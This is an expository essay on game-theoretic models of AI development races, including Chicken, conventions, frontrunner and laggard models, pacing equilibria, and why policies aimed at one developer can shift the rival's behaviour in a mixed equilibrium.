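Risk dominance requires each side to know a good deal about the other's payoffs. A convention requires only a difference both sides can see, such as which of them is ahead, and a shared expectation about what follows from it. Maynard Smith and Parker analysed animal contests of this kind in 1976. Yee (2018), in *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games*, extends the idea to human property.

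Yee adds a third strategy, the possessor, to hawk and dove. A possessor fights if it owns the disputed thing and retreats if it is the intruder. When losing a fight is harmful enough to make the game Chicken, possessor is the only evolutionarily stable strategy of the three, meaning that newcomers who behave differently can't spread through a population of possessors.

The convention need not be fair to be stable. Yee shows that it stays stable even if land is so scarce that players are rarely owners. With ten players for every plot, a player is the owner in only about one dispute in eleven. An intruder still does best to retreat, because the owner will fight and the average payoff from a fight is negative. This would hold even for an intruder who could never own a plot. If AI developers followed the rule that the leader races, the leader would get 7 and its rival 1 for as long as the lead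 lasted, and the rival would do worse by breaking the rule alone.

A convention can also override risk dominance. If both sides expect the leader to race, its rival should pause even if the leader is the more dangerous side.

However, both sides need to agree about who is ahead. Yee recounts an experiment on swallowtail butterflies, whose males hold hilltops and wait there for females. Larry Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days, keeping the other one in a dark room, until each behaved as the owner and chased off intruders, who left without much of a fight. When he released both on the same day, they fought for many minutes and injured each other seriously. (A virus wiped out his butterflies before he could finish, and he never published the study.)

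AI developers could make the same mistake. Fudenberg and Koh note the gap between the models AI firms have deployed and their internal models, which are often private. If two firms each know their own unreleased work but only the other's public work, both could believe they lead. Both would then race under a rule that the leader races, and both would pause under a rule that the leader pauses, at least until one noticed the mistake.

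### When only the frontrunner would pause

So far either side could have been the one to pause. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel and colleagues at KU Leuven model two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, whose unequal strength can by itself determine which one pauses. They are in one of four "worlds", depending on the gap between them and how bad a catastrophe would be. Both pause in Safe Harmony, both race in Preemption, and Trust is a stag hunt. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

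Each state i has a safety level s_i, which is 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races. A racing state that wins therefore has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. With j as the other state, state i's expected payoff is:

P(i wins) × [s_i − (1 − s_i)C] + P(i loses) × [s_j(1 − W) − (1 − s_j)C]

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and both states lose C in a catastrophe. W is the winner's advantage. When W = 1, the loser gets nothing even without a catastrophe.

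If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the capability gap and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. Racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ and s is the racing safety level of 0.85. The paper derives two thresholds for each state. In both, p is the probability that the rival would win if the two made the same choice:

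- Against a pausing rival, pause if C ≥ (W/(1 − s))(1 − e^(−B))p − 1.
- Against a racing rival, pause if C ≥ (sW/(1 − s))(e^B − 1)p − 1.

The example below uses a gap of 0.3, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. Its figures follow from these formulas, but the paper shows the four worlds only as regions on a map.

| | Pauses against a pausing rival if C is above | Pauses against a racing rival if C is above |
|---|---|---|
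| **Frontrunner** | −0.75 | −0.06 |
| **Laggard** | 3.93 | 17.8 |

The frontrunner pauses at any C of zero or more. It would win 95% of the time at equal pace. Racing against a pausing laggard would raise that to 99%, which is too small a gain to justify a 15% chance of catastrophe. Against a racing laggard, its chance of winning safely is 82% if it pauses and 81% if it races, because it would then win 95% of the time but 15% of those wins would end in catastrophe.

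The laggard has less to lose from a catastrophe because its chance of winning is small to begin with. If the frontrunner pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 5% to 18% and roughly triples its chance of a safe win. It races as long as C is below about 3.9, meaning that a catastrophe would be less than about 3.9 times as bad as a safe win would be good.

With C = 2, for example, the frontrunner's expected payoff is 0.76 when it pauses and the laggard races, but only 0.54 when the roles are swapped. This is the opposite of Chicken, where the pausing side would prefer to swap.

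The model contains no Chicken unless C is negative, meaning that a state regards catastrophe as a benefit. In Chicken, C must be low enough that a state races against a pausing rival but high enough that it pauses against a racing one, so the threshold in the right-hand column must be the lower one. If we add 1 to each threshold, the right-hand one is always s × e^B times the left-hand one, a factor of 3.8 at σ = 0.1. The right-hand threshold can be lower only if this factor is below 1, which requires e^(−B) to be larger than s. In that case 1 − e^(−B) is smaller than 1 − s, so the left-hand threshold is below Wp − 1. Neither W nor p can exceed 1, so that threshold is negative, and a state would race against a pausing rival only if C were negative too.

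Subversion requires a laggard that thinks losing control of a superintelligence would be at most about four times as bad as winning would be good. According to the paper, civilisational collapse or extinction could be far worse than any strategic gain would be good, and a laggard that agreed would pause too. The laggard's limit on this ratio falls from 3.9 to about 2.5 if the value of the prize, W, is 0.7 instead of 1, and to about 1.9 if the uncertainty, σ, is 0.2 instead of 0.1.

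Subversion also needs a large lead. With C = 2, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the frontrunner pauses against a racing laggard only if it would win at least 85% of the time at equal pace. With a smaller lead it races too, and the states are in Preemption unless that figure is below about 58%. In that case the laggard is also willing to pause as long as the frontrunner does, which puts them in Trust. The American Enterprise Institute, which the paper quotes, objects that pausing alone would give China an enormous advantage. In this model, that objection holds for a state that is slightly ahead but not for one that is far ahead. The paper doesn't estimate how large the American lead is.

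In the model, the number 0.85 sets both how dangerous racing is and, through B, how much faster it is. The number is based on surveys of AI researchers about catastrophic outcomes, which did not measure how much speed a state would gain by accepting that much danger. A laggard that gained little speed by cutting corners would have less reason to race.

### A leader that waits for its rival

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, the leader pauses and the follower races, but the leader is waiting for its rival to catch up. They wrote after Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow frontier development so that safety research could keep up. They ask whether firms that care only about profit would ever slow down without a government making them.

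Two firms each choose a speed between zero and one at every moment, and their capabilities grow accordingly. Safety advances at a fixed speed, v, below one. When the more capable firm's capability exceeds the level of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. The risk depends only on the size of that gap, so a follower adds no danger by catching up. Catching up does increase the follower's profit, because a firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

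In Fudenberg and Koh's "pacing profile", the follower races. The leader may also race for a while, but then it pauses until safety or the follower catches up. If the leader is already level with safety, it develops at safety's speed. Once the firms are tied and level with safety, both develop at safety's speed. If they are tied slightly ahead of safety, both pause until it catches up.

Whether the pacing profile is an equilibrium depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and λ the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would lower the payoff from racing from the safety line as much as the actual risk does. Of pacing and perpetual racing, only racing is an equilibrium when λ is below (1 − v)(α − β), only pacing is when λ is above (1 − v)α, and both are equilibria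 when λ is in between.

The two cutoffs differ because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. A firm that slows down loses growth at rate α, but gets back β if its rival slows down too. A firm will therefore slow down alone only if the danger is greater.

In one of their examples, whether the leader slows down depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. With α = 2, β = 1 and v = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and λ is 0.9. The leader starts at a capability of 0.20, level with safety, and the follower starts at 0.10. If the follower will slow down once it has caught up, the leader does best to pace, and both firms are safe from then on. If the follower will race forever, pacing until the follower catches up and then racing is worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once, so the leader does not slow down.

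Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. Secrecy makes it harder, because a firm whose internal progress becomes visible only after a delay L can race unnoticed and build a lead of (1 − v)L before its rival reacts. In the intermediate range of danger, pacing can fail if this delay is too long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the delay.

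The pacing profile isn't always an equilibrium either. If the leader starts too far above safety, it keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth, and the firms would be in danger during the wait.

### Why everyone might be equally careless

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) seems to rule out one-sided restraint. In its model, all developers choose the same restrictions in every pure-strategy equilibrium, even if some fear a catastrophe much more than others.

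Each developer i chooses x_i, how loosely it restricts its technology. A catastrophe occurs if the loosest choice exceeds an unknown threshold. Otherwise, developer i wins the competition with probability x_i^α divided by the sum of all the developers' x^α, where α measures how decisive a technological advantage is. Every developer loses 1 in a catastrophe, and winning is worth π_i to developer i.

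Danger depends only on the loosest developer's restrictions, so a stricter developer can loosen its own to match without adding danger, and doing so improves its chance of winning. All developers are therefore equally strict in equilibrium. The developer that values winning most determines how loose an equilibrium can be, because it has the strongest reason to loosen further.

The common level can be very dangerous. In Polborn's numerical example, the chance of catastrophe rises in proportion to x, and a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. If α is 3, a developer that is 10% looser than its one rival wins about 57% of the time, and his formula gives a chance of catastrophe of about 7% in the safest equilibrium. If α is 30, the looser developer wins about 95% of the time, and that chance is about 42%. The danger in this model is greatest with two competitors, because a small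 loosening is less likely to decide who wins when there are more. Bueno de Mesquita, Polborn and colleagues later found the reverse for firms that divide a fixed total of resources.

Polborn, like Fudenberg and Koh, assumes that only the most advanced or least restricted system counts toward the danger. Polborn's developers choose their levels simultaneously, with no head start, so a stricter developer closes the gap immediately. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing profile, the follower wants to close the gap for the same reason but needs time, and the leader can hold back in the meantime. If it does, the firms end up level, as Polborn's do.

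Polborn's assumption differs from that of the KU Leuven model, in which only the winner's safety level matters. In the KU Leuven model, a frontrunner that pauses removes most of the danger because it will probably win. With C = 2, the chance of catastrophe is below 3% if only the laggard races and 15% if both do. Under Polborn's assumption it would be 15% in both cases, so the frontrunner would gain no safety by pausing while the laggard races, and would race to keep its 95% chance of winning. With the other numbers unchanged, Subversion would become a stag hunt, in which both states pause or both race.

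Polborn notes that if loosening restrictions or investing in the technology is expensive in itself, a developer that values winning much less than its rivals may loosen or invest less than they do. This could bring back one-sided restraint, but by the least interested developer rather than the leader or the most worried one.

### What the pausing side gives up

In the Chicken example with equal sides, the pausing side's chance of coming first falls from 50% to 20%. The racing role is worth 6 more than the pausing role, so each side has a strong reason to make the other pause, either by threats and commitments or by holding out longer.

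A frontrunner in Subversion gives up much less. Its chance of winning falls from 95% to 82%, so it remains the probable winner. It would still prefer the laggard to pause, but threatening to race wouldn't be very convincing, because racing would cut its own payoff from 0.76 to 0.51 when C is 2. The laggard knows this, which may explain the name Subversion. In an idealised race experiment from 2026, falling behind also led to unsafe development.

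In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader restrains itself by giving up its lead and the extra profit that comes with it. It can accept this loss if it trusts the follower to slow down later, or if the danger is so great that a short pause is worthwhile even against a rival that will never stop. If neither condition holds, a leader with good reason to pause may keep racing because it doubts its rival.

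It is harder to say whether a government would accept second place to avoid a catastrophe. Polborn quotes Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who learned in 1942 that an atomic bomb might set off a reaction in the atmosphere or the oceans. Compton wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. He later set the acceptable risk at about three in a million, and the project went on after calculations put the risk slightly below that. Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. According to Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, a similar fear contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue a bomb.

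## The mixed equilibrium and the effect of raising one side's risk

Both sides can use a convention, a large lead or a known difference in danger to predict which of them will pause. Without any such clue, each side has to guess what the other will do, and they may end up in the mixed equilibrium.

In the mixed equilibrium, if side 1's racing becomes more dangerous, side 1 races as often as before and side 2 races less. If side 1's racing becomes safer, side 2 races more, and in the running example total expected harm rises.

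### Finding the two probabilities

Suppose side 1 expects side 2 to race with probability q2. By racing instead of pausing, side 1 gains the racing advantage, g, whatever side 2 does. It also adds its own risk, r1, whatever side 2 does. The interaction risk, k, arises only if side 2 races too, so racing adds an expected q2 × k of it. Side 1's expected gain from racing is therefore:

g − r1 − q2 k

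If this is positive, side 1 should always race, and if it is negative, side 1 should always pause. Side 1 is willing to randomise only if it is exactly zero, which gives:

q2 = (g − r1)/k

The same reasoning about side 2 gives q1 = (g − r2)/k.

In the mixed equilibrium, side 2's probability of racing, q2, is the value that leaves side 1 indifferent between racing and not racing. That value equals side 1's critical risk, so q2 depends on side 1's risk and not on side 2's.

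With g = 3, k = 5 and both own risks at 1, each side races with probability (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4. Side 1 then expects 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × (−2) = 3.4 from racing and 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 from pausing. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) gives the formula S/(T + S − R) for the probability of pausing in this equilibrium when the payoff from a mutual race is 0. Adding 2 to every payoff in the example makes the mutual-race payoff 0 without changing either side's preferences, and the formula then gives 3/5, or 0.6.

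Both sides pause 36% of the time, exactly one races 48% of the time, and both race 16% of the time. The payoff of 3.4 is well below the 5 each would get from a mutual pause, and also below the 4 each would average if they tossed a coin to decide which of them races.

The expected harm to each side is q1 r1 + q2 r2 + q1 q2 k. In the base case this is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.6. Half of this harm comes from the interaction risk, even though mutual races are fairly rare.

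### Making one side more dangerous, or safer

Now let side 1's own risk rise to 2 or fall to 0, with everything else unchanged.

| Side 1's own risk | Side 1 races | Side 2 races | Both race | Expected harm | Side 1's payoff | Side 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

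Side 1 races with probability 0.4 in every row because that probability keeps side 2 indifferent, and side 1's risk cancels out of side 2's decision.

In the first row, a safety improvement on one side raises the total harm. Side 1 racing alone no longer carries any risk, yet both sides are in more danger than before. If a catastrophe is a loss of 100, its probability rises from 1.6% to 1.8%.

If both sides had kept racing with probability 0.4, the improvement would have cut expected harm by 0.4, to 1.2. But side 2 now races with probability 0.6. Its extra racing adds 0.2 through its own risk and another 0.4 by making a mutual race more likely, so expected harm ends up at 1.8.

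These numbers aren't a fluke. Substituting the formulas for q1 and q2 into the expected harm gives:

expected harm = (g² − r1 r2)/k

Raising either side's own risk lowers this number, as long as the other side's own risk is above zero. This is because side 2's response has to leave side 1 exactly as willing to race as before. If r1 falls by 1, the interaction harm that side 1 expects when it races must rise by 1, which cancels the whole benefit of the lower r1. Side 2's extra racing also adds more of side 2's own risk.

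Side 1's payoff also falls from 3.4 to 2.6 when it becomes safer, while side 2's rises to 3.8. A developer that expected to be in this equilibrium would therefore have a reason to leave its systems dangerous, or at least to let its rival think it was afraid of them. Under risk dominance the incentive is reversed, because the side that seems less worried gets to race.

The two approaches also predict different behaviour. When side 1's own risk is 2, making it the more dangerous developer, risk dominance selects the equilibrium in which side 1 pauses, but in the mixed equilibrium side 1 races alone 32% of the time and side 2 only 12%.

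Safety improvements backfire only when the rival's probability of racing can adjust, so they don't backfire in the one-sided equilibria, where that probability stays at zero or one. If side 1 races alone, the harm equals side 1's risk, so lowering that risk lowers the harm by the same amount. If side 2 races alone, side 1's risk doesn't affect the harm.

The pattern also ends once side 1's own risk passes 3, because the game is then no longer Chicken. As the risk rises toward 3, side 2's probability of racing approaches zero, while side 1 still races 40% of the time. Above 3, side 1 does better by pausing whatever side 2 does, so side 1 always pauses and side 2 always races. It is hard to believe that a tiny increase in risk would make real developers swap roles in this way.

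### Four kinds of change

"Raising the risk" to a side could mean several things, not all with the same effect. The table starts from the base case and makes one change at a time. Expected harm always means the actual harm to each side, even when one side fears greater harm.

| Change | Side 1 races | Side 2 races | Both race | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
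| Side 1's own risk rises from 1 to 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.4 |
| Side 1 alone fears the interaction risk twice as much | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.0 |
| The prize is worth 15 instead of 10 to side 1 alone | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 2.5 |
| Both own risks rise from 1 to 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| Both own risks fall from 1 to 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| The interaction risk rises from 5 to 10 for both | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
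| The prize is worth 15 instead of 10 to both | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 3.85 |

Side 2 races less when side 1's systems become more dangerous to everyone. It also races less when side 1's own fear of a mutual race increases, and this lowers expected harm more because the fear adds no danger. The fear has this effect only if side 2 knows about it, because side 2 is the one that adjusts.

A more valuable prize has the opposite effect. If AGI is worth 50% more to side 1, it takes a bigger deterrent to keep side 1 indifferent, so side 2 races 70% of the time. Side 1's expected payoff rises only from 3.4 to 3.65, because side 2's extra racing offsets most of the gain.

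If both sides' own risks rise from 1 to 2, both race half as often, as one would expect. But each side races less because the other's risk has risen. An observer who saw two developers become more dangerous and more cautious together would naturally conclude that each was responding to its own danger, and only a change in one side's risk would show that this was wrong.

Total harm also falls when both sides' own risks rise together. Expected harm drops from 1.6 to 1.0 when both own risks double, and rises to 1.8 when both fall to zero. The explanation here is the more familiar one that people take more risks when they feel safer. In this equilibrium, the extra racing adds more harm than the lower risk removes. A higher interaction risk reduces total harm for the same reason, so a measure that made mutual races less dangerous would increase total harm by making them much more frequent.

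Abraham and colleagues mention unequal payoffs as a possible extension of the RAND model. One country might value coming first more than the other does, or be better at pushing the risks of unaligned AGI onto others. They write that this would affect each country's strategy but don't work out how. In the mixed equilibrium of the extended model, a difference in one country's payoffs would affect only the other country's strategy. If one country escaped half of its own risk, it would race as often as before, but its rival would race 50% of the time instead of 40%.

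### Police, speeders and the Robinson Crusoe fallacy

In mixed equilibria in general, changing one player's payoffs alters the other player's mix rather than the player's own, and game theorists knew this long before anyone applied it to AI. *An Answer for the Self-test on Mixed Strategies*, a teaching note on the economist Eric Rasmusen's website, calls this a well-known peculiarity and illustrates it with a tennis serve. The server chooses between forehand and backhand, and the receiver guesses which side to cover. When one of the receiver's payoffs is raised to 90, the receiver's probabilities stay at 0.4 and 0.6.

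Wittman's *Counter-intuitive results in game theory* (1985) was an early treatment of the result, but the political scientist George Tsebelis made it notorious by applying it to crime. Tsebelis's *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989) begins with the decision whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain doesn't depend on what you decide, so you can treat it as fixed. A driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the chance of meeting police that way, because the police respond to how much speeding there is. Tsebelis calls the mistake of treating police like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint.

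In his game, drivers prefer to speed when no police are around and to obey the limit when police are present. The police prefer to enforce the limit when drivers are speeding and to save the effort when they aren't. If the police patrol, drivers slow down, so the police stop patrolling, drivers speed up again, and the police resume patrolling. No pair of pure strategies is stable, so the only equilibrium is mixed.

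Suppose a driver gains 2 by speeding when there is no patrol and loses 8 when there is one (these numbers are illustrative, not his). Drivers are indifferent between speeding and obeying the limit if the police patrol 20% of the time. If a higher fine raises the loss to 18, drivers are indifferent at 10%. The police then patrol half as often, and drivers speed as much as before, because how much they speed depends on what patrols cost the police and what the police gain by catching an offender.

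Tsebelis proved that this holds for any payoffs of this kind. A heavier penalty leaves the frequency of offending unchanged and reduces the frequency of enforcement. Rewarding good behaviour, for example through welfare policies that make crime less attractive, has the same two effects. He concluded that changing how often people offend requires changing the payoffs of whoever does the monitoring.

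He accepted that a heavier penalty would deter people in the short run. The police would then find fewer offenders and enforce the law less, and offending would return to its old level. He also argued that the result doesn't require drivers to be expert strategists. It holds if each side is slightly unsure of the other's payoffs, if both switch to whatever has been paying better, or if only the police plan ahead. With many crimes and many ways of policing them, a change in one player's payoffs either changes which options that player mixes or leaves that mix unchanged and changes the opponent's.

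As evidence, Tsebelis cited Daniel Nagin's 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences, which found the research too weak to confirm that penalties deter. This is thin support, as Tsebelis more or less acknowledged by calling it indirect. His theory predicts that studies will find no clear effect, but bad data would produce the same result.

He thought the fallacy was common, and two of his other examples are closer to AI policy. Regulated firms comply if they expect an investigation and violate the rules if they don't, while the agency would rather investigate only violators. Larger fines would then lead to fewer investigations and the same amount of violation. (A firm might violate the rules even if it expects an investigation and take its chances in court. The equilibrium is then pure, and the argument doesn't apply.) The same argument applies to economic sanctions that would cost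 the target country more than it gains from misbehaving. If they would cost it less, it always misbehaves.

Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, found a similar paradox in arms agreements, where better verification technology is used less often. In the speeding game, a camera that never missed would also be used less often, because fewer checks would be enough to keep drivers indifferent between speeding and not speeding.

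Whether Tsebelis's advice to change the inspector's payoffs works depends on who moves first. In *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, Andreozzi (2004) finds that when the inspector can commit to a policy before the public acts, stronger incentives to enforce the law lead to more offences. One possible explanation is that an inspector who earns a large reward for each offender caught may prefer to inspect slightly too rarely to deter anyone, so that there are offenders to catch.

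The debate that followed was partly about whether a one-shot game was the right model. It included an exchange between Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), in *Crime and Punishment*. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in a different paper also titled *Crime and Punishment*, thought that Tsebelis's criticism of policy analysis that leaves out strategic opponents remained valid.

The most important limitation for an AI race is one that Tsebelis stated himself. His result is for games with no pure equilibrium, where the players can settle only on the mixed one, but Chicken has two pure equilibria. He put games with several equilibria in a separate category, in which the players look for a common signal to choose between equilibria, and the frequency of each outcome depends on the frequency of the signal. The indifference calculation is the same in Chicken as in the speeding game, but his reason for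 expecting players to reach the mixed equilibrium doesn't apply.

### Policies aimed at one developer

If two developers were in the mixed equilibrium, the usual ways of making one of them more careful would work mainly through the other.

Suppose a subsidy for safety research at side 1 lowers that side's own risk from 1 to 0 and changes nothing else. Side 2 then races more, and expected harm rises to 1.8, as above. Giving side 2 the same research would make side 1 race more too, but expected harm would stay at 1.8 because r1 r2 is already zero.

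But safety work often takes time, which reduces the prize a developer can expect from racing. Suppose the safer way of racing gains side 1 only 2 in expected prize instead of 3, while side 2 would still gain 3 by racing. Side 1's gain net of its own risk is then 2, the same as before the subsidy, so side 2 has no reason to race more. Both sides race with probability 0.4, and expected harm falls from 1.6 to 1.2. A safety measure backfires in this equilibrium only to the extent that it makes racing more attractive on balance, so a measure that slows the developer down is less likely to backfire than one that doesn't.

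Liability has a different effect, because it makes racing less attractive without making it more dangerous. If side 1 expects to pay 1 in damages whenever it races, it still races 40% of the time, but side 2's probability of racing falls to (3 − 1 − 1)/5 = 0.2, and expected harm falls to 1.0. The result is the same if the damages go to side 2, as long as side 2 receives them whether or not it also races. A payment of 1 to side 1 for pausing would have the same effect on behaviour, much as rewards and penalties are interchangeable in Tsebelis's game.

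Being liable raises side 1's payoff from 3.4 to 4.2, even after damages, because its rival races half as often. A developer might therefore lobby for strict liability that applied only to itself, though that would be unusual.

Raising the penalty on side 1 from 1.9 to 2.1 more than doubles expected harm, from 0.46 to 1. At 1.9, side 1 races 40% of the time and side 2 almost never races. At 2.1, side 1 does better by pausing even if side 2 also pauses, so side 1 never races and side 2 always does.

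The effect of a warning depends on whom it convinces. Suppose side 1's own risk is 2, but everyone believes it is 1. Each side races with probability 0.4, and the true expected harm is 2.0. If a public warning convinces side 1, and side 2 knows that it has, side 2's probability of racing falls to 0.2 and expected harm falls to 1.4. Side 1 still races with probability 0.4, although it now believes its risk is higher. A public warning that convinced only side 2 would change nothing, because side 1's racing would harm side 2 whether or not side 2 raced.

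After a private warning, side 1 still expects side 2 to race 40% of the time. Racing is no longer worth it at that rate, so side 1 pauses, as the person giving the warning presumably hoped, and expected harm falls to 0.4. Once side 2 notices that side 1 has paused, it will race for certain and the harm will rise to 1. Tsebelis described the same short-run deterrent effect, but in Chicken the adjustment need not lead back to the mixed equilibrium.

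A policy that applies to both developers avoids most of these complications. If each expects to pay 1 in damages whenever it races, each races 20% of the time and expected harm falls to 0.6. If each expects to pay more than 2, neither races. The difference between 0.6 and the expected harm of 1.0 under the one-sided policy gives a rough idea of how much more harm a two-sided policy could prevent, but enforcing the same rule on two companies in one country is hard, and enforcing it on two superpowers is much harder.

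Abraham and colleagues' case for cooperation also depends on both the United States and China believing that the risks of acceleration exceed the benefits of coming first. In the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, both countries would race less often if they came to share this view, but if only the United States adopted it, only China would race less often.

Raising the risk for everyone doesn't always change behaviour gradually, however. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* computes the equilibria of a race in which each player has four strategies, at maximum private risks of 10%, 60% and 90%. The equilibria are pure, so both players' behaviour can stay exactly the same as the risk rises. The equilibrium strategies are the same at 10% and 60%, and begin with unsafe play. At 90%, the equilibrium switches to a strategy that starts safe and then copies the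 opponent.

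## Whether the mixed equilibrium can be taken as a prediction

Governments and AI developers don't decide whether to race by tossing a coin, so if "side 1 races with probability 0.4" describes anything real, the 0.4 must refer to something else. Game theorists have proposed several interpretations. The mixed equilibrium's odd result, that a change in one side's risk alters only the other side's behaviour, holds under some of them but not others. A more basic problem is that two sides reacting to each other tend to move away from the mixed equilibrium even if they start there.

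### Randomising on purpose

Deliberate randomising makes sense when being predictable would hurt a player. Rasmusen (1992), in *Heterogenous players and specialized models*, gives an example from American football. If the offence comes to dislike passing, it still passes as often as before, and only the defence's mix of plays changes. Presumably the defence guards less against passes, which makes passing work better. Tsebelis also thought that players mix to avoid being outguessed, and suggested looking for mixed strategies wherever people use spies.

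Chicken is different, because a side that has decided to race wants its rival to know. The rival will then pause, and the racer gets 7 instead of the 3.4 it expects in the mixed equilibrium. Only a side that has decided to pause wants to keep its decision secret, since a rival that found out would race and leave it with 1. But if racers always announce their decision, a rival can infer that a silent side has decided to pause.

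If the two sides literally randomise, neither has a motive to produce the odd result either. When side 1's own risk rises from 1 to 2, the mixed equilibrium requires side 2 to race 20% of the time instead of 40%, because that keeps side 1 indifferent. But side 2's incentives haven't changed and side 1 still races 40% of the time, so side 2 expects the same payoff however often it races and has no reason to keep side 1 indifferent.

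### Private information that looks like chance

*Games with randomly disturbed payoffs* (Harsanyi, 1973) interprets the mixed equilibrium without assuming that either side randomises. Each side knows something about its own payoffs that its rival doesn't, so its choice looks random to the rival. Game theorists call this purification, because each side plays a pure strategy.

In the running example, each side's net gain, defined as its racing advantage minus its own risk, is 2. Suppose instead that each side's net gain is equally likely to be anywhere from 1.9 to 2.1, and that only the side itself knows the figure, perhaps from unpublished safety tests. If its rival races with probability q, racing also brings an expected interaction harm of 5q, so a side races when its net gain is above 5q. In equilibrium, each side races if its net gain is above about 2.02, which happens 40.4% of the time.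 Each side knows what it will do and why, but its rival knows only that the chance of it racing is 40.4%.

As the range narrows, that figure approaches 0.4. Game Theory 101's *The Purification Theorem* summarises the general result that almost every mixed equilibrium is the limit of pure equilibria of this kind as the private differences shrink to zero.

In van Damme and Carlsson's model, by contrast, a little uncertainty about payoffs led to the risk-dominant equilibrium. Both sides in that model see noisy versions of the same facts, so each can infer something about what the other has seen. Here, a side learns nothing about its rival from its own figure, and both one-sided equilibria remain alongside the mixed one. So purification offers a sensible interpretation of the mixed equilibrium, but no reason to expect it over the others.

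Whether the odd result holds depends on how uncertain each side is about the other. In the table, side 1's own risk rises by 1 and both sides know it, so side 1's whole range moves down by 1.

| Range of each side's net gain before the change | Each side races, before | Side 1 races, after | Side 2 races, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1.9 to 2.1 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
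| 1 to 3 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| −2 to 6 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.59 |

With a range of 1 to 3, the side that has become more dangerous races more, which is even odder than the earlier result. With a range of −2 to 6, that side races much less and its rival races more, as most people would expect. The change happens when the range is wider than the interaction risk, which is 5. There is then only one equilibrium, and neither side can count on the other to yield.

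With a range that wide, each side is unsure whether the other is playing Chicken at all. Between −2 and 6, a quarter of possible rivals would pause even if they were certain the other side would pause, and an eighth would race even if they were certain the other side would race. This may fairly describe what Washington and Beijing know about each other's views on AI risk.

### Beliefs about the rival

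Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, treat a player's mixed strategy as the other player's belief about what that player will do. The 0.4 for side 1 is then the probability side 2 assigns to side 1 racing, and side 1 may already have decided whether to race.

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* shows that two players' beliefs form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other believes. Many theorists had thought that the equilibrium also had to be common knowledge, meaning that each player knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The paper admits that its own authors had written similar things.

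Under this reading, raising side 1's own risk to 2 changes only the probability that side 1 assigns to side 2 racing, which has to fall from 0.4 to 0.2. It has no predicted effect on what either side does, because both sides are indifferent given such beliefs and might choose either action. The odd result is now about beliefs, but it is still puzzling. Side 2's incentives haven't changed, so it's hard to see why side 1 should now think it half as likely to race. To forecast how often both sides race, one also has to assume that the beliefs are accurate on average.

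It's also a lot to assume that two rivals know each other's beliefs about what they will do. *Epistemic game theory*, a handbook chapter, finds that the assumptions behind such results are often very strong and hard to see as justifying an equilibrium. It suggests that theories of learning may justify Nash equilibrium better. But in Chicken, learning supports the mixed equilibrium only if there are many interchangeable players.

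### Shares of a population

In a large population, the 0.4 can be the share of players that always race. Suppose many similar firms keep meeting at random and play Chicken with the usual payoffs each time. As with the hawks and the milder fighters, racing has a lower expected payoff than pausing when more than 40% race and a higher one when fewer do, so the share returns to 40%. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, likewise concluded that the stable strategy in symmetric contests is likely to be mixed.

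The odd result does not appear here. If every firm's own risk rises to 2, the share of racers falls to 20%. If the risk rises for only a tenth of the firms, those firms stop racing, and 44% of the others race, which keeps the overall share at 40%.

Safety improvements also no longer raise expected harm. If a tenth of the firms cut their own risk from 1 to 0, those firms always race, and the share of racers among the rest drops to a third. The expected harm from a meeting between two firms falls from 1.6 to 1.4. In the two-sided mixed equilibrium, the same improvement by one side raised it to 1.8.

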